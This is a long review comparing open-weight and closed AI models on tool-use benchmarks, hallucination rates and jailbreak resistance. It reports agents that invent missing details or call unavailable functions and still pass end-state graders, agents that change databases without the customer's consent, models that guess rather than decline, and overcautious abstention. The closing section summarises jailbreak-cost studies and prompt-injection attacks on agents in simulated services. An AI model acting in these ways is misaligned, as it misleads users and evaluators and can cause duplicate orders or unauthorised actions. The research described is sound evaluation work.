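xLAM-2-70b passed 149 of the 200 conversations with a missing detail, but asked a question in only 17 of them. So at least 132 of its 149 passes, or 89%, involved no question at all. Anyone choosing a model by accuracy would pick it over every other model in the table.

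The first two rows are the closest to a before-and-after comparison, because xLAM-2-8b is a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose from 4.3% to 71.8%, while the share of conversations in which the model asked for a missing detail fell from 53.0% to 19.5%. Asking rarely helped Llama, which almost never finished the task afterwards, but it is a useful habit that the fine-tuning seems to have reduced.

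A plausible explanation is that the training data favored action. Salesforce built its tasks around functions that change the database and kept only conversations that reached the intended end state. A model that imitates these conversations sees many examples of an agent completing tasks and probably few in which the right response is to say that a tool is missing. The leaderboard's grader has the same weakness as the training-data filter because both check the end state, so the problem can arise without anyone cheating. But Zhao and colleagues didn't run training experiments, so they can't say which part of the training caused it.

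General-purpose open models were much better at asking for missing details. Qwen3-8B, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 all asked in about 85% of the conversations that lacked one, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The open models were worse at refusing when a function was missing. GLM 5.1 passed 69.5% of those conversations but refused in 37%, so some of its passes are suspect too. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro refused in about two-thirds.

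Zhao and colleagues describe both closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, as well calibrated. But GPT-5.4 asked for missing details in only 44% of cases, about half as often as the much smaller Qwen3-8B, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 had roughly the same profile as the specialised fine-tunes. The differences therefore depend more on how a developer trained the model than on whether its weights are open.

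### How much does this matter?

If the agent eventually completes the task, an earlier failed call with a placeholder value is harmless in some deployments. In others, the invented value might be a real customer's account number, or the call might have effects that are hard to undo. In one audited conversation, the user wanted to buy shares while the order function was unavailable. xLAM-2-8b called it anyway, with the right arguments, and called it again when the function came back, which created a duplicate order. The model had called the missing function in 92% of the 78 audited conversations in which it failed to refuse.

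Some of the improvement in accuracy is surely real. xLAM-2-70b passed 82.5% of ordinary conversations, in which nothing was missing, compared with 57.0% for GPT-5.4, and invented details can't explain that gap. But a 25-point lead over a leading 2026 model is odd for a fine-tune of a 2024 model. GPT-5.4 solved 86% of the airline tasks and 77% of the retail tasks on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, so its low score on the Berkeley leaderboard probably has as much to do with that test's conventions as with the model's ability to use tools.

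Zhao and colleagues found a similar omission in τ²-bench's scoring. The benchmark's rules require the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before changing the database, but the score doesn't check this. In the airline tasks, Qwen3-14B got consent for only 29% of its changes, while five closed models got it for 89% to 100%. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b got it for 92%, so open models can learn this too.

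A model can also pass some τ²-bench tasks without changing the database. xLAM-2-8b never changed it in these tests and still passed 46% of the airline tasks, because many of them require no change. It passed only 5% of the retail tasks, whereas Salesforce had reported 58% for the same model on the original version of the benchmark. With a different simulated customer, it passed 30%. A difference this large suggests that the setup, perhaps including how the researchers hosted the model, was partly responsible for the low score.

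The study has other limits. Software assigned the action classes partly by searching for certain phrases, and it counted any response containing a tool call as a tool call, even if the model also asked a question. Counting those questions would raise recall by at most 4.5 points in the cases the researchers checked, which doesn't change the overall finding. The audit's two independent raters were language models, not people. Gold action recall also doesn't measure whether models ask too many questions, which would annoy customers. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the missing information always arrives one turn later, but a real customer who sees the agent carry on may assume that nothing was missing.

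A partial fix may not require any training. Zhao and colleagues replaced suspect tool calls with a fixed message saying that the agent couldn't proceed. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and was unchanged in the other. When they instead told the model to try again without a tool, it refused more often, but accuracy fell in 11 of the 12, mainly because the model often needed a tool when it got this instruction. The fixed-message version used the benchmark's labels to identify wrong calls, so a company would need its own way to identify them.

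Better training data could also help. The developers of Apertus, an open model family from Switzerland, added lists of tools to training conversations that didn't need any. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the smaller of the two models then nearly doubled its predecessor's score on questions where the right answer was not to call a tool. Learning when not to call a tool is related to learning to say "I don't know" to a factual question, a reliability problem that has its own tests.

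### A scoring error that favoured weak models

Some scores are inflated for reasons unrelated to training. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026) translated τ-bench into Japanese and found a flaw in the original. When a model returned an empty response or a badly formatted tool call, the software treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and left the attempt out of the average if the problem persisted.

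This hardly affects strong models, but it can greatly change the score of a weak one. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its 150 airline attempts with an empty response and still scored 93.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. When Yano and colleagues counted empty responses as failures, its score in a new set of runs was 28.7%. They also found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use.

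An error like this could easily make a small fine-tune look as if it had closed a gap of 50 points or more. This is another reason to score the original weights and the fine-tune under identical conditions and to read some transcripts before believing the result.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

With the scoring corrected, the best open-weight models are level with a strong closed model on τ-bench:

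| Model | Type | Airline (%) | Retail (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open-weight | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open-weight | 81.3 | 85.4 | 97.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | open-weight | 80.0 | 82.5 | 88.9 |

Yano and colleagues tested more closed models on the Japanese version. Claude Fable 5 was the best overall, with GLM-5.2 close behind. Kimi-K3 did badly in Japanese, scoring 49.1% on the retail tasks, but this may understate its ability because one instruction in the prompt led it to send customers computer-formatted text instead of ordinary sentences. These scores all average single attempts, and Kimi-K3 looked much weaker on the simulated business tasks described earlier when it had to succeed 20 times in a row.

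Results vary more on harder tests. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 191 long tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images and audio. Every model used the same 27 tools and the same agent software. In 148 routine tasks the model had to follow known rules, such as applying an expenses policy to a pile of receipts. In the other 43 it had to work something out, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet.

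The open-weight Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 162 of the 191 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 166. Each solved 28 of the 43 harder tasks. Moonshot published Kimi-K3.1-Pro's weights on 4 November, two months after OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. That is a short lag, but Liu and colleagues counted only one run per task for each model and did not test Claude Fable 5.2, which by then had the highest general capability score.

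Kimi-K3.1-Pro worked less efficiently. On the harder tasks it made 62 tool calls on average, compared with 26 for GPT-6 Astra, and processed about five times as much text. Some of the extra calls were sensible checks, but in successful attempts only 34% of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's calls produced new evidence or helped to obtain it, compared with 52% of GPT-6 Astra's. A limit on the number of steps would therefore hurt the open model more. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on writing rules to detect cyberattacks. DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out of messages on 12 of 50 tasks at the usual limit of 70, but on none at a limit of 250. With enough messages, open-weight models matched the strongest closed models on this test, and GLM-5.3-flash did so at less than a tenth of their cost.

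Novel tasks can still produce very large gaps. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tested agents on reading and editing the weights of other language models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 7.5. Qwen is a small model, and the smallest closed models scored about the same, so size accounts for some of the difference. But few developers will have trained their models for this kind of work, so equal scores on τ-bench may not mean equal performance on unfamiliar tasks.

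### Successor releases now set the pace

The leading open-weight models in these tests are all developers' own releases. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi-K3, solved 131 of the 191 tasks in the study by Liu and colleagues, so Kimi-K3.1-Pro closed 89% of the gap to GPT-6 Astra. Fine-tunes no longer stand out as they did. On the corrected τ-bench, Qwen3.5-27B solved more than 80% of the airline and retail tasks without outside tuning. In 2025, the fine-tune xLAM-2-70b, with more than twice as many parameters, solved 45% of the airline tasks and 67% of the retail ones. The benchmark has changed since then, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

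The most likely reason is that developers now do this training themselves. Llama 3 came without built-in tool calling, which left an easy improvement for Groq and Glaive to make. Meta added it in Llama 3.1, about a week after Groq and Glaive's announcement. By 2026 tool use had become a central part of the final stages of training. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, for example, trained separate experts for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction-following, then merged them into one model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that all post-training of this 375-billion-parameter model took 13.3 days, excluding data preparation and waiting. The model scored 65.3 on a revised version of Toolathlon, ahead of the closed GPT-5.6 Terra. An outside team that wants to improve on such a model has to find something its developer missed.

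Much of the published research on fine-tuning for tool use still starts from small, old models. For example, *RC-GRPO* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024. This is a reasonable way to study a training method cheaply, but it won't produce the best open-weight agent.

The tuned Qwen3.8-27B's gains on simulated business tasks suggest that outside tuning is still worthwhile for a company with a fixed set of tools. The example of xLAM-2 shows that, before relying on such gains, the company should check whether the tuned agent still asks for details a customer leaves out.

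## Do hallucination rates fall after release?

It's unclear whether hallucination rates fall after release, because nobody appears to have tracked one released model's rate as outsiders worked on it. Experiments do show that fine-tuning can make a model guess less. The sharp drops seen in some open-weight model families came with successor releases, in one case 25 points in under three months. In February 2026 an open-weight model had the lowest rate on the most widely reported test. Open-weight models also have less factual knowledge than the best closed models, and declining to answer more often doesn't close that gap.

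### How AA-Omniscience counts a hallucination

Most of the comparable figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, reworded or dropped ambiguous ones, and tried them on leading models to keep the set hard. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. The model has no search tool or reference document, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

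A second language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

Artificial Analysis calculates three measures from these grades:

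- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate looks only at the questions the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part.
- The Omniscience Index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining a question neither adds nor subtracts anything.

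The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 33 correctly and 26 incorrectly, and declines the other 41. Its hallucination rate is 39%, because it gave a false answer to 26 of the 67 questions it didn't answer correctly. But 44% of the answers it gave were false (26 of 59), and it gave a false answer to 26% of all questions.

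The rates also depend on the test conditions. The test questions are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so a model will give false answers far less often in everyday use. But the test also tells models to decline when unsure, which few users do, and without that instruction a model may guess more.

### Separating what a model knows from how often it guesses

Let *a* be accuracy and *h* the hallucination rate, both as fractions. The model fails to answer correctly on a share 1 − *a* of the questions, and it answers a fraction *h* of those wrongly. Wrong answers therefore make up (1 − *a*)*h* of all questions, which gives

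$$\text{index} = 100 \times [a - (1 - a)h]$$

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has an accuracy of 33% and a hallucination rate of 39%. The formula gives 33 − 67 × 0.39, or about 6.9. Artificial Analysis reported an index of 6 in *Kimi K2.6* (2026), and rounding in the two inputs is enough to explain the difference.

If Kimi K2.6 declined every question that it now answers wrongly, *h* would be zero and its index would rise from 6 to 33, which is its accuracy. A developer could in principle achieve this 27-point gain without teaching the model any new facts. Raising the index above 33 would require more knowledge.

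To reach that ceiling, the model would have to decline every question it would otherwise get wrong and answer every one it would get right. A model that declines every question scores 0 on the index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when the test launched. The hallucination rate is even easier to improve by declining questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%, although it is a tiny model poorly suited to factual questions. A low hallucination rate is therefore a good sign only if accuracy doesn't drop.

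### Kimi, GLM and MiniMax

The table shows how two open-weight model families changed during 2026. Artificial Analysis published the hallucination rates, the indexes, and all the accuracies except Kimi K2.5's. The other figures follow from the formula.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January) | 32 | 43 | 24 | 64 | −11 |
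| Kimi K2.6 (April) | 33 | 26 | 41 | 39 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 46 | 28 | 26 | 51 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24 | 22 | 54 | 29 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 25 | 21 | 54 | 28 | 4 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 already hallucinated less than its predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, which had a hallucination rate of 74% according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Kimi K2.6 came out 83 days after K2.5. Its accuracy was almost the same, so nearly all of its 17-point gain in the index came from declining questions that K2.5 would have answered wrongly. When the test launched, the lowest hallucination rate was 26%, for the closed model Claude 4.5 Haiku. K2.6 closed about two-thirds of the gap between K2.5's rate and that one.

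The rate then went back up to 51% with Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as a regression, although the index rose to 18 because the model knew much more. The regression is smaller than it looks. The share of all questions that the model answered wrongly rose by less than two points, from 26% to 28%, so a user who cares about how often the model misleads them would have noticed little difference. The larger change was that K3 answered many more questions correctly and declined far fewer, and the hallucination rate's denominator excludes correct answers. If K3 had given exactly as many wrong answers as K2.6, its rate would still have risen from 39% to 48%, three-quarters of the reported increase.

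Z.ai's GLM family improved even more abruptly. In *GLM-5* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported that the index rose from −36 for GLM-4.7 to −1 for GLM-5. The hallucination rate fell by 56 percentage points because GLM-5 declined to answer more questions, giving it the lowest rate of any open or closed model tested at the time.

The formula shows that accuracy also fell from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5, probably because GLM-5 declines some questions that it could have answered correctly. If GLM-4.7's hallucination rate was 100%, the highest possible, its accuracy was 32% and GLM-5's was 30%. At any lower rate, the difference is larger. For instance, if GLM-5's rate was close to the 29% of GLM-5.1, accuracy fell from about 27% to 22%. A loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop, because GLM-5 has twice as many parameters as GLM-4.7 and Z.ai trained it on more text.

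After that, progress nearly stopped. Artificial Analysis, in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), found that GLM-5.2 attempted 47% of questions, the same share as GLM-5.1, and was only about a point better on accuracy and hallucination rate. It gained 11 points on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. Z.ai evidently improved the model at science and office work without making it noticeably better at declining questions it can't answer correctly.

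Less evidence is available for MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Jackson and colleagues cited its M2 model as one that did well on general capability but scored poorly on their index because of a high hallucination rate. By April 2026, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 was 34%, slightly below the 36% for Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. All three families had reached rates below 40% within half a year of the test's launch.

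Small differences in these series mean little. Artificial Analysis gave K2.5's rate as 64% in January and 65% in April. In August it replaced the model that grades the answers, although Artificial Analysis (2026) says this moved most models by less than a point on its general index. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* made a bigger change in October by dropping questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, which has 3,000 questions, so an apparent decline between the two versions may only reflect the change of questions.

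Developers training on the public questions, a common worry with public benchmarks, doesn't seem to have affected scores much on this one. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. When it launched the new version, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points, and the correlation was 0.991. This benchmark therefore doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the longer lags that researchers have found on private capability tests.

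### Closed models know more but don't always guess less

Open-weight models were never uniformly behind on hallucination rates. When Artificial Analysis launched its *AA-Omniscience* test in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and xAI's Grok 4 had 64%. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, by then more than a year old, had 51%, one of the lowest rates among the models tested. That low rate put it ahead of larger and much newer Kimi K2 models on the test's index. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with 4.8 points because its rate was 48%, even though GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered more questions correctly.

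The contrast was larger in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. That gives a hallucination rate of roughly 73%, far above Kimi K3's 51% and GLM-5.2's 28%. The three models gave false answers to similar shares of all questions (24%, 28% and 21%, respectively), but Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly, compared with 46% for Kimi K3 and 25% for GLM-5.2.

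The 25-point index gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 is entirely due to knowledge. If K3 had guessed as readily as Claude Fable 5.1, its index would have been about 7 instead of 18. Even if GLM-5.2 had declined to answer every question it got wrong, it would have scored 25, which is 18 points below Claude Fable 5.1.

The two parts of the gap also have very different lags. An open-weight model matched the hallucination rate of the best closed models in February 2026. Kimi K3 reached 46% accuracy in July. The best closed models scored lower than that when the test launched on 16 November 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro, released two days later, scored 56% on a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published the following spring. The lag in accuracy was therefore eight months when Moonshot first offered K3 through its own service, and longer by the time the weights were released. The usual lag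 on public tests of general capability is shorter, at four to six months.

One explanation is that a model's knowledge depends on its size. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a strong correlation between size and accuracy among the models tested, but none between size and hallucination rate. This fits the Kimi series, where accuracy hardly changed while the models stayed at one trillion parameters and rose sharply when Moonshot increased the count to 2.8 trillion. Late in training, a developer can change how readily a model guesses, whereas a larger model costs more to train and run.

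How much the knowledge gap matters depends on whether the model can look things up. A model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate can be a good choice for a system with a search engine, since it will search when it lacks the answer. Jackson and colleagues give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has an accuracy of only 16%. They also argue that search can't fully replace knowledge, because a model has to interpret a question correctly to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis had seen a model take "MCP" in a programming question to mean "Multi Client Persistence", so searching for that phrase would not have helped. The question was clearly about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

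The closed models have since improved on behaviour too. Grok 4.20 had brought xAI's rate down to 17% by April 2026. On the new version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and the highest index, 54. Its accuracy works out at about 59%, compared with 68% for Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 46. Gemini 4 Carbon leads despite its lower accuracy because it answers only about one question in 22 wrongly. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered many questions correctly but still hallucinated frequently, so Google made this improvement within a year. The open-weight models that matched the best closed rates in February are again behind today's best rate.

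### Why models guess

OpenAI researchers offered an influential explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), with one part about initial training and one about what comes later.

During initial training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling and grammar almost perfectly because they follow rules. An obscure person's birthday follows no rule, so a model that hasn't memorised it can only produce a plausible date. The paper derives a lower bound on the rate of these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model's expected error rate on birthday questions is at least about 20%.

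Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of admitting they don't know an answer because of the tests developers use to judge them. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

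They propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Guessing raises the expected score if *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be much too low for medicine or law, and a penalty of 9 would raise it to 90%.

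OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its own models on SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model is two points more accurate, but by Artificial Analysis' formulas its hallucination rate is 99%, compared with 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, and its index is −51, compared with −4.

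Developers' recent behaviour fits this account. By February 2026, AA-Omniscience was part of Artificial Analysis' general index, which developers like to quote, and GLM-5 took the lead among open-weight models partly because of its lower hallucination rate. Several model families cut their hallucination rates in the same months. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers may have been working on the problem anyway, and Kimi K2.5 had already improved on its predecessor by January.

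A model can answer one more question correctly, make no new mistakes, and still score slightly worse on Artificial Analysis' current general index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 gets roughly 68 questions out of 100 right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. If a model with that profile correctly answered one of the ten it had declined, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, which would add 0.10 to the general index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, or by 2.2 points, which would subtract 0.11. The Omniscience Index doesn't have this problem, since one more right answer always raises it.

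### What fine-tuning does to the same weights

All the changes described so far came from developers' next models. Researchers have also published several before-and-after comparisons of the same weights, mostly on small models and using tests other than AA-Omniscience.

The most direct approach is to train the model to say when it doesn't know. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked LLaMA-family models a set of questions and checked the answers. They then fine-tuned each model on the same questions, adding a statement that it was sure to those it had got right and a statement that it was unsure to the rest. The tuned models became better at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data. This matters because a model that had only memorised which questions to decline wouldn't help with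 new ones. The training data also has to be specific to each model, since a question that one model should decline may be easy for another.

Another approach teaches the model to prefer true statements over false ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write several answers to the same request, such as a short biography. They scored the answers without human labels, either by checking the claims against reference articles or by measuring the model's confidence in them. They then trained the model to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the tuned model's factual error rate was 58% lower than that of Meta's own chat version in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. The paper came out in November 2023, four months after Llama 2. This is about as fast as the early repairs to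 tool use, although the comparison was with Meta's tuning of the same base model, not with the best closed model.

Reinforcement learning can apply the Omniscience Index's scoring rule during training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across four tests on open-weight Llama and Qwen models, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. *TruthRL* also warns that simpler ways of encouraging abstention can make a model so cautious that it declines questions it would have answered correctly. GLM-5's apparent loss of accuracy looks like a mild case of this. Such overcaution is the opposite of the fault found in tool use, where tuned models acted when they should have asked.

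None of these methods adds much knowledge, so they can only narrow the part of the gap that comes from behaviour. Trying to add knowledge by fine-tuning can increase hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training questions whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than it learned from questions it could already answer. As it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers about other things. This is probably because the training rewards the model for stating things it had no basis for, so it learns to do the same on other questions. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm. The model in this study was Google's closed PaLM 2, but the mechanism should also apply when a hospital or law firm fine-tunes an open-weight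 model on its own facts.

These experiments show that outside developers can change how readily a model guesses, often with modest resources, but they don't show how quickly the models people download improve. Measuring that would require a dated series of community fine-tunes of one model, all scored on the same test as the original weights, and no such series seems to exist for hallucination. The tool-use leaderboards came closer to providing one because fine-tuners competed on them and submitted their models, but there has been no similar contest for hallucination.

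The closest example on AA-Omniscience is Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, which the chip company Nvidia made by shrinking and retraining Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It outscored much larger models on the index. It counts as a community fine-tune, though Nvidia has more resources than most developers of such models. Without a score for the original Llama, it isn't clear how much Nvidia's training contributed.

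### Answering from a supplied document

Many companies give a model a document and ask for a summary or an answer based on it, instead of relying on the model's memory. In these tasks, a hallucination is a statement that the document doesn't support, even if it's true.

Hallucination rates on summary tests are much lower than on AA-Omniscience, and models can rank differently on the two. One reason is that summary tests give the model the information, so a small model that knows little is at much less of a disadvantage. The other is that the rates have different denominators. Summary tests measure the share of all summaries that contain an unsupported claim, whereas AA-Omniscience leaves out every question the model got right. The same model can therefore have a rate of 4% on a summary test and 60% on AA-Omniscience.

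Further training can also raise the hallucination rate on supplied documents. In January 2025 the software company Vectara reported in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* that R1 added unsupported claims to 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for V3. DeepSeek had built both from the same base model and had given R1 extensive training in reasoning. R1 was better at mathematics, but someone who upgraded from V3 because of R1's general scores would have found unsupported claims in more than three times as many summaries.

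Hallucinations are harder to check for in longer work. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test built by the company Harvey, in which an agent reads case files and writes documents such as memos and deposition summaries. In Harvey's studies, hallucinations were one of the main factors in which of two thorough answers legal experts preferred. The version of the test current in late 2026 therefore gives no credit for a document with even one serious hallucination. One language model flags possible false statements, with evidence from the files, and another rechecks each one and discards the mistaken flags. The check covers contradictions of the case files, invented quotations and claims about the case with no basis in the files. It leaves out errors about case law and statutes, which depend on the tested model's own knowledge and are closer to what AA-Omniscience measures, so a law firm choosing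 an open-weight model would need to look at both tests.

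## Does resistance to jailbreaks improve after release?

A downloaded model's own resistance to jailbreaks doesn't change after release unless someone trains the model further. Outside developers have published safety fine-tunes within three months of major open releases. These did much better than the original models on standard tests, but human attackers still jailbroke some of the most promising ones. Some recent open-weight models refuse almost every direct request for harmful help but are still not hard to jailbreak. The company behind a closed model can strengthen its service at any time, so the gap in resistance between open and closed models can widen after release.

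### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Developers build some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights. They can remove dangerous material from its training text and train it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets these safeguards, although further training can weaken them.

Companies put other safeguards around the models they host. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models trained to recognise dangerous content, check requests and answers and can block either. The company can also monitor for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban the accounts responsible. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, the company can update its classifiers without changing the model. A downloaded model comes with none of these safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, divides safeguards in much the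 same way, and adds a third level for tests that help a developer decide how to release a model.

The safeguards around a hosted model can greatly reduce successful misuse. Suppose that refusal training stops 80% of attempts at misuse, and that a classifier catches 95% of the rest. If the two fail independently, 1% of attempts succeed against the hosted service and 20% against a downloaded copy without the classifier. Someone whose account is banned after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding on the hosted service, while someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying. The real benefit is probably smaller than in this example, because an attack that fools the model may be more likely to fool the classifier too.

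A jailbreak score for a closed service therefore measures the whole system, while a score for downloaded weights measures only the refusal training. Which comparison is fair depends on the question. Someone worried about misuse should test each model as an attacker would find it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new safety index that does this, testing closed models through their developers' services and running open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. A bank choosing a model for its chatbot would learn more from testing the open-weight model with the filters it plans to use. Comparing how well developers do refusal training would require removing the closed models' outer safeguards, which outsiders usually can't do.

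Researchers can test an open-weight model with and without the developer's filter, using the same weights. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and through another host with no filter. However, the model's reasoning mode was on in the first setup and off in the second, so any difference between the results can't be attributed to the filter alone.

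Hosted models can change without a new version coming out. The nonprofit SecureBio now regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most scores were flat between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change made the model more useful rather than more resistant to misuse, but it shows that a closed model's release-day score may be out of date a few months later.

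An open-weight model's score can also change when the model itself hasn't. The security company F5 scores models' security every month, and F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) shows that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B rose from 77.58 to 81.13 in July. Alibaba can't alter copies that people have already downloaded, so the likeliest causes are a change in the test, a change in how the model was served, or noise. GPT-5.5 rose by 13 points in the same update. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards, but some of the rise may have the same causes as Qwen's.

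### How open and closed models compare

In the third quarter of 2025, a monitoring project tested models from 15 leading developers for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. In a separate jailbreak test covering 31 kinds of attack, only 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. Despite their high scores, the closed group was about as safe as the open-weight group overall because it also included much weaker models, which lowered its average.

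FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has measured how far apart closed models are. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four of them and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. The results appear in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

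| Closed model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |

The strongest models were thus at least 240 times as expensive to break as the weakest. These estimates assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools with little effort. For some models, expertise raised the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Its July leaderboard included no open-weight models, so it doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models. Some closed models, however, are evidently cheap to break.

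In a direct comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). The institute eventually broke every model it tested, but the time needed for some rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort rather than to smarter models. If that is right, open-weight models won't become much harder to jailbreak just by catching up in general capability.

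An attacker has more to gain from an agent, because it can send money or delete files as well as write text. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 3,876 adversarial tasks in more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Software checks the final state of each service, for instance whether an unauthorised payment went through, so an agent can't pass just by sounding cautious. The attacker is the user in the direct tests, and an outsider trying to hijack an honest user's agent in the indirect ones.

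The highest success rate for direct attacks was 59.6%, against an agent running the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chen and colleagues concluded that agents built on open-weight models were the easiest to misuse directly, while closed models were much better at recognising malicious intent. The ranking was different for indirect attacks, where outsiders succeeded most often against agents using Google's agent software, at 55.7%. Attacks on Claude Code, the most robust agent, still succeeded more than 25% of the time.

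DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, whereas Claude Code is Anthropic's own product with its own protective instructions. Some of the gap may come from the agent software, so running every model in the same software would give a better estimate of the difference between the models.

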